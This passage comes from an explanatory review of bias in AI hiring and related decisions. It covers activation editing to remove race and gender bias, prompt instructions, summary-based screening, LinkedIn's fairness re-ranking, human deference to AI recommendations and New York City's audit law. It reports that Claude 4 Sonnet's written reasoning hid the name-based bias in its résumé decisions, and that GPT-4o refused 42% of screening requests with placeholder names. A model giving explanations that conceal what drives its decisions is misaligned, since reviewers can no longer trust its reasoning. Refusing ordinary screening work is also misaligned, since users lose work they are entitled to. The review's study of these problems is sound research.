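The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found none that mentioned race or gender. The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model treated the same career in military and government IT as transferable experience for "Tamika Williams" and as a reason to reject "Todd Baker". Either explanation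 looks reasonable alone, so a reviewer would have to compare the two to notice a problem.

### Editing the model's activations

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' activations, the representations that a model computes for each token at each layer. They used a four-step method called affine concept editing.

1. Find the group means. Suppose the average activation is r₊ = (8, 5) for texts about White people and r₋ = (2, 1) for texts about Black people. The difference is (6, 4).
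2. Whiten the difference, which here means dividing each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers that always vary a lot do not dominate. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the result is (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, this gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).
3. Find the midpoint. The group means lie at r₊·u = 8.8 and r₋·u = 2.0 along this direction, so the midpoint is b = 5.4.
4. Shift every new activation to the midpoint while the model runs:

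v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8), the midpoint is 5.4 and v = (7, 4), then v·u = 7.4, which is 2 above the midpoint. Subtracting 2u = (1.2, 1.6) from v gives (5.8, 2.4), whose dot product with u is 5.4, equal to the midpoint. The edit makes this adjustment for a race direction and a gender direction, at every token and every layer.

Removing the whole component along u would have moved the same activation by 7.4 instead of 2, to (2.56, −1.92). In early trials, this cruder edit left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

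The edit does not guard the attribute in the sense used for concept erasure, because a linear attacker could still learn something about race. In the example, the edited group means are (5.96, 2.28) and (4.04, 3.72). They still differ because whitening turned u away from the line between the original means, so the condition proved in *LEACE* does not hold. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit by whether decisions became fairer.

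### What the edit changed

They computed the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' short synthetic scenarios and applied them to the real résumés, so the edit had to work on text unlike the text it was built from. The table shows results with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favor Black or female candidates, and negative gaps favor White or male candidates. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

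| Model | Race gap: before, after | Gender gap: before, after | MMLU: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, −0.6 | 6.8, 2.4 | 79.9%, 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1, −0.5 | 0.3, −0.5 | 75.7%, 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.1 | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | 2.6, 0.7 | 73.2%, 69.5% |

The remaining bias was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, including in tests with General Motors' details and the top-10% rule. But these figures are averages, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. The edited Mistral favored White candidates by 3.2 points with one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 with another. The largest gap left with any single instruction was 5.4 points, in favor of women, which is still much better than the results with instructions alone.

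The edit closed the gaps differently in different models. In Mistral, the interview rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for White candidates hardly changed. In the smaller Gemma-3, both rates rose to about 67%, from 58.6% for Black candidates and 48.3% for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a new rate higher than either group's old one. The edit also raised this model's overall interview rate, so an employer using it would have to check how many candidates it now accepts.

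An earlier attempt to erase race information worked less well. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan (2025) cut bias by about half in two much smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, but their edit generalized poorly to prompts with a different template. Nguyen and Tan located the race information with Distributed Alignment Search, a method for finding the parts of a representation that causally affect the model's answer. The newer edit may generalize better because it acts on every token and layer, or because larger models represent race more consistently, but the models and prompts differ too much to tell.

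Karvonen and Marks note that their prompts still don't fully match real hiring conditions, since most had no detailed job description. All the résumés came from one field. Customers of GPT-4o or Claude couldn't apply the edit.

### Later tests of instructions and anonymous résumés

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, gave each one 12 male and 12 female names, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B score the candidates from 1 to 10. Women's names raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points, and the effect was significant in every model except Llama. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender reduced the gap to 0.14 points, which was not a statistically significant change.

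This supports the finding that instructions are unreliable, although Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording. They did not test an internal edit.

Removing the names eliminated almost the whole gap, which was inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in the names. In practice, a résumé can still reveal gender without the name, as Leininger and colleagues found. GPT-4o also refused to answer 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

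*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) also found that prompts did not consistently reduce bias. Its experiments come from a 2024 thesis and use models that are now old: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One prompt asked the models for reasons, and another stated that the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion require fair evaluation. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

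One weakness is the measure of bias, which is 1 minus the p-value. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if gender had no effect. With about 3,000 answers per gender, a small gap and a large one can both score close to 1, so a prompt could halve the gap without appearing to help.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the cultural markers in their nameless Singapore résumés affect hiring decisions. They used 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model chose between a résumé with the markers and the same résumé without them. In the other, the model scored every version from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job.

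Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked highest in both tests, and Malay and Indian candidates lowest. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 points. Asking the models for a short explanation first slightly raised the average gap in both tests, though it narrowed the gap for about half the models and widened it for the rest.

Some of these markers can also be qualifications, which might explain the preferences. To check this, Tan and colleagues compared résumés that differed only in the languages listed. None of the jobs required a particular language, but all four models in this test chose the Chinese-associated version most often. This makes job relevance a weaker explanation. It is still possible, because Mandarin could be useful to an employer in a city where about three quarters of the residents are Chinese.

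### Bias that passes through a summary

In some hiring systems, one model summarizes a résumé and another model or a recruiter judges the summary. For *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues generated nearly a million summaries with four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. They used names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. The first three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how well the candidate suited the job.

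The factual sentences changed little when the candidate's name changed, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed noticeably. Given the same résumé and a chief executive's job, Llama described one candidate's "ability to direct staff" but credited another directly with "staff management".

GPT-4o-mini and Gemma then scored each candidate's fit from 1 to 10. When they read the full résumé, the average scores differed between the racial and gender groups. When they read only the evaluative sentence, these differences nearly disappeared, but scores for the same résumé varied more from name to name. The share of résumés whose scores differed by at least 2 points rose from 5.4% to 14.0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 8.1% to 20.6% with Gemma. An audit that compared only group averages would miss this increase. When the models read the whole summary, the shares were 5.9% and 8.3%, about the same as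 for the full résumé.

Most of this instability probably has little to do with race or gender. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large change in wording, rerunning the model with the same name also produced one. Running a model twice on each résumé would therefore find most of these cases without information about the candidate's group.

### Why studies disagree about which groups models favor

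Older research often found the opposite racial preference. Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) found that models preferred White-associated candidates to Black-associated ones, and both Tan and colleagues and Nghiem and colleagues cite it. In *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), most preferences ran the other way. That study had ten open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, released in 2025 or later, choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations.

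| Study | Models | Sign of the group | Form of choice | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 2024 or earlier | Names | Retrieval | White |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 2024 or earlier | Names, pronouns | Yes or no; score; salary | Women in hiring, men usually in pay |
| Karvonen and Marks | 2024 to 2025 | Names, colleges | Yes or no | Black, female |
| Tan and colleagues | 2025 | Languages, activities, hobbies | Choice of two; score | Chinese, Caucasian; often male |
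| Hoffstedde and colleagues | 2024 to 2026 | Names | Score | Female |
| Bone and colleagues | 2025 or later | Names, graduation year | Choice of two | Younger; slightly Black and female |

The type of model could explain part of the disagreement. A retrieval system typically turns a job description and each résumé into representations and ranks the résumés by their similarity to the job description. It doesn't generate an answer about whom to hire, so the training that changes how chat models respond to race may hardly affect it.

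Bone and colleagues tested the effect of such training by comparing each model with its base version, which had only been pretrained. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 chose Black candidates about 7 points less often than White ones, but after further training the gaps were close to zero. The other eight models showed almost no average change in racial bias, and the base models already favored women by 2 points on average. Further training can therefore reverse or remove a racial preference, but a general overcorrection during training doesn't explain all the results.

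The studies also signal group membership in different ways. Hoffstedde and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both had models score résumés, but women did better in the first study and men in the second. The first used names, which carry no information about ability, while the second used hobbies such as baking or building computers, which a model might connect with the job. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) found another indirect disadvantage. Seven models gave interview answers containing phrases such as "I think" an average of 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 when the same content sounded confident. Women use such phrases more often, but in the interview study the paper cites, the difference was only 22.1 versus 20.3 per 1,000 words, so the average penalty for women would be far smaller than 0.7 points.

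Subtle signs probably don't always favor the majority, since the college names in Karvonen and Marks' test gave Black candidates an advantage. The Singapore study compared different groups in a different country, so its results don't contradict Karvonen and Marks' results on race.

The response format affects how large a model's preference looks. Suppose a model prefers one of two equally qualified candidates by a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. If it scores them in whole numbers, both will usually get the same score, and if it makes yes-or-no decisions with a lenient standard, it will accept both. If it has to choose between them, it may pick the preferred candidate every time.

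The form of the task can even change which group a model favors. Tan and colleagues found that Malay and Indian men ranked above women from the same groups when models scored résumés, but below them in direct comparisons. In Gerszberg and colleagues' experiments, models were on average 14% more likely to hire women, but most models offered women lower salaries. The average pay gap across industries was less than 3 cents on the dollar.

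Prompts also affect the gap, but adding detail doesn't always make it large. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues (2025), *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, which included job descriptions and locations and found differences of only 1% to 2%. With the same company details, GPT-4o's racial gap ranged from 1.3 to 9.6 points depending on the anti-bias instruction. An employer therefore can't infer a system's bias from a study that used the same model with a different prompt.

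Most of these studies tested only race and gender, but the most consistent bias Bone and colleagues found was by age. All ten models chose applicants over 45 less often than those under 35, by 1 to 13 points, with graduation year as the only sign of age. Further training had widened the gap in eight of them. In the open model Olmo, for which intermediate versions are available, fine-tuning on example answers raised the gap from 5 to 10 points. That stage also brought the largest improvement in matching candidates' skills to the job.

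Similar biases across models could add up if many employers used these models. In 20.1% of cases with an older applicant, at least nine of the ten models preferred the competing candidate, compared with 14.5% of cases with a younger applicant.

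## 2019 to 2026: evidence from systems in use and the people who use them

In the hiring tests, researchers invented or altered the applications, and no employer acted on a model's answers. Studies of systems in use are rarer, and most measure a step well before anyone is hired.

### User names in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can remember a user's name and use it in later chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the name changes the answers. They worked at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and had 1.1 million first messages that subscribers had sent up to January 2024. They used six models to generate new answers to these messages, as if the user had a typically female or a typically male name, but did not examine the answers the subscribers had received. The models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, are now old.

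GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being told which name had produced which. It had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Some pairs look stereotyped by chance, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. For example, a request for "ECE" projects could concern early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the name, a quarter of the pairs will match the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. The researchers therefore used a net rate:

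net rate = share of pairs that match a stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

In this example, the net rate is 0. On a random sample of English chats, the net rate was below 0.1% for gender. It was highest for open-ended requests such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had a net rate above 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. The results for gender are more reliable than those for race, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names.

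Eloundou and colleagues also tested four of the models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterward. One example suggests that part of this improvement came from better answers in general. When asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o-mini wrote about infants to a user named Melissa and about chromosomes to one named Anthony. The final version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11, an answer that contains no stereotype. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of any debiasing method.

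With GPT-4o-mini, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user wrote. A test of the model without these features would not have shown the difference.

The researchers changed only the name, so they could not detect bias that depends on how people write, such as the dialect bias Hofmann and colleagues found. They also state that they cannot determine how the different answers affect users' lives.

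### Re-ranking candidates on LinkedIn

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a fairness method that LinkedIn tested on live users. When recruiters search LinkedIn for people to contact, the search retrieves everyone who meets their criteria, and a machine-learning model scores them. The fairness method changes only the order in which these people appear. It uses neither an adversary nor a language model.

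At every point in the list, the method tries to keep each gender's share close to its share among all the people who meet the criteria. If 40% of those people are women, the first k results must include at least 0.4 × k women, rounded down. If the highest scores all belong to men, men take the first two places, but the third goes to the highest-scoring woman because 0.4 × 3 is 1.2. The fourth goes to a man and the fifth to a woman, because 0.4 × 5 is 2.

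Geyik and colleagues relate this to equality of opportunity by assuming that everyone who meets the search criteria is qualified. But a person can match a recruiter's filters without being able to do the job.

For three weeks in 2018, a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw the adjusted rankings and the rest saw the ordinary ones. Results were representative in 33% of searches with the ordinary rankings and 95% with the adjusted ones. The more underrepresented gender typically had about 77% of its target share of the top 100 places in the ordinary rankings, compared with 99% in the adjusted ones. (The 77% and 99% figures assume natural logarithms, as in the paper's formula. A worked example in the paper uses base 10, which would change the 77% to 55%.) The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced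 the method for all recruiters worldwide.

This is strong evidence that the method changed what recruiters saw, but the results table has no figures for hires or for messages to women. The unchanged total could mean that recruiters contacted more women and fewer men, or skipped the added women and contacted the same men as before.

LinkedIn's method uses gender instead of hiding it, like Gate, which gives a classifier the protected attribute as an input. Geyik and colleagues found correcting the ranking easier in practice than removing bias from the data or during training, partly because other features also reveal the attribute. The correction also works with any scoring model, so developers can keep it when they replace the model.

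### When a person makes the final choice

Recruiters can ignore a ranking, and many employers have a person review a model's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people follow biased recommendations in an online experiment. The recommendations were simulated, so the results are evidence of how people behave but not of how any particular product performs.

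The 528 participants, all living in the United States, completed 1,526 usable screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded tasks in which a participant chose that person. Every remaining choice therefore included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

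Participants first chose without recommendations and then saw recommendations with different amounts of bias. The moderate bias was as strong as the bias the researchers had measured in three language models used for retrieval, and ran in either the same or the opposite direction. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favored White candidates | How often people chose more White candidates |
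|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, whichever group they favored. They resisted the most extreme bias only a little, still following those recommendations about 85% of the time for low-status jobs. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants became about 45 points less likely to favor White candidates.

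These results suggest that human review is a poor substitute for debiasing the model. If a developer removed a moderate bias from the recommendations, most of its effect on people's choices would probably disappear. But a debiasing method that overcorrected would pass a new bias on to those choices. The experiment can't show whether balanced recommendations would help a prejudiced recruiter, because the participants had no significant racial preference without AI.

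The experiment may also overstate how closely recruiters follow AI. Because the main candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by accepting the recommendations, and they had little time and no stake in the result. An employer who would have to work with the person might examine the candidates more carefully. But there was no detectable difference in behavior between participants with hiring experience and those without it. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI system's bias.

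### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Mayuga (2025), who headed the department that enforces the law, explained this requirement in *Oversight Hearing on the Impact of Automation*. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

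The audits compare how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

In the hiring example from the beginning, the classifier accepted 60% of group A and 31% of group B, so B's impact ratio is 0.52. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but American employers often use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio can prompt an investigation. Because the ratio measures demographic parity, even a classifier that made no mistakes would have a ratio of only 0.5 in this example. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, for which Bone and colleagues found the most consistent bias.

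Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers counted 18 audits, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers a tool only if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them.

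Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, which could be used against them in a lawsuit. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit but did not publish it. The published ratios are therefore probably better than a typical tool's. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

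Employers may pool their data with those of others that use the same software, so a ratio may be poor evidence of one employer's decisions. Employers left out a fifth of the ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing firm, also describe problems with the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered.

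New York City enforced its AI hiring law weakly for at least the first two years. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes. When state auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible for enforcement. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce the laws it oversees more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

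### Measuring what happens to people

None of these studies measures what happens to people when a debiased language model is used in real hiring, lending or medical decisions. A field test by Pisanelli (2022) comes closer. According to *Computer says 'no'* (2023), screening résumés with a simple language model reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. The paper does not describe the model as debiased, so the result can't be credited to debiasing. But it suggests that a useful test should compare a model with the people it would replace, as well as with an ideal of no bias.

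Access to data is one obstacle to such studies. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on Wilson and colleagues' experiment, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get because it is sensitive and private. Companies also have little reason to help if the results could expose them to lawsuits.

Even a company willing to share its data may not know its applicants' race or gender. Researchers can guess from names, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large and the guesses are wrong for 20% of each, regardless of who gets hired. Each guessed group is then 80% one group and 20% the other, so a real gap of 10 percentage points in hiring rates appears as 6 points.

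The outcomes of rejected people are harder still to obtain. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 45 of the approved borrowers in each group repay. The lender's records look fair, but they don't show how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If that number is 5 in group A and 30 in group B, the lender approved 45 of the 50 reliable borrowers in A and only 45 of the 75 in B, which are true-positive rates of 90% and 60%. The same problem arises when a hospital uses a model to choose which patients get a diagnostic test, since the hospital may never learn which of the others were ill.

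A lender could estimate the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject, but it would have to bear the losses. Employers would find this harder, because each trial means hiring someone. A randomized comparison like LinkedIn's needs less information. An employer could randomly assign job openings to the original or the debiased model, then count how many people from each group got interviews and jobs with each model. That would show whether debiasing had narrowed the gap in hiring, but not whether equally capable applicants had the same chance.
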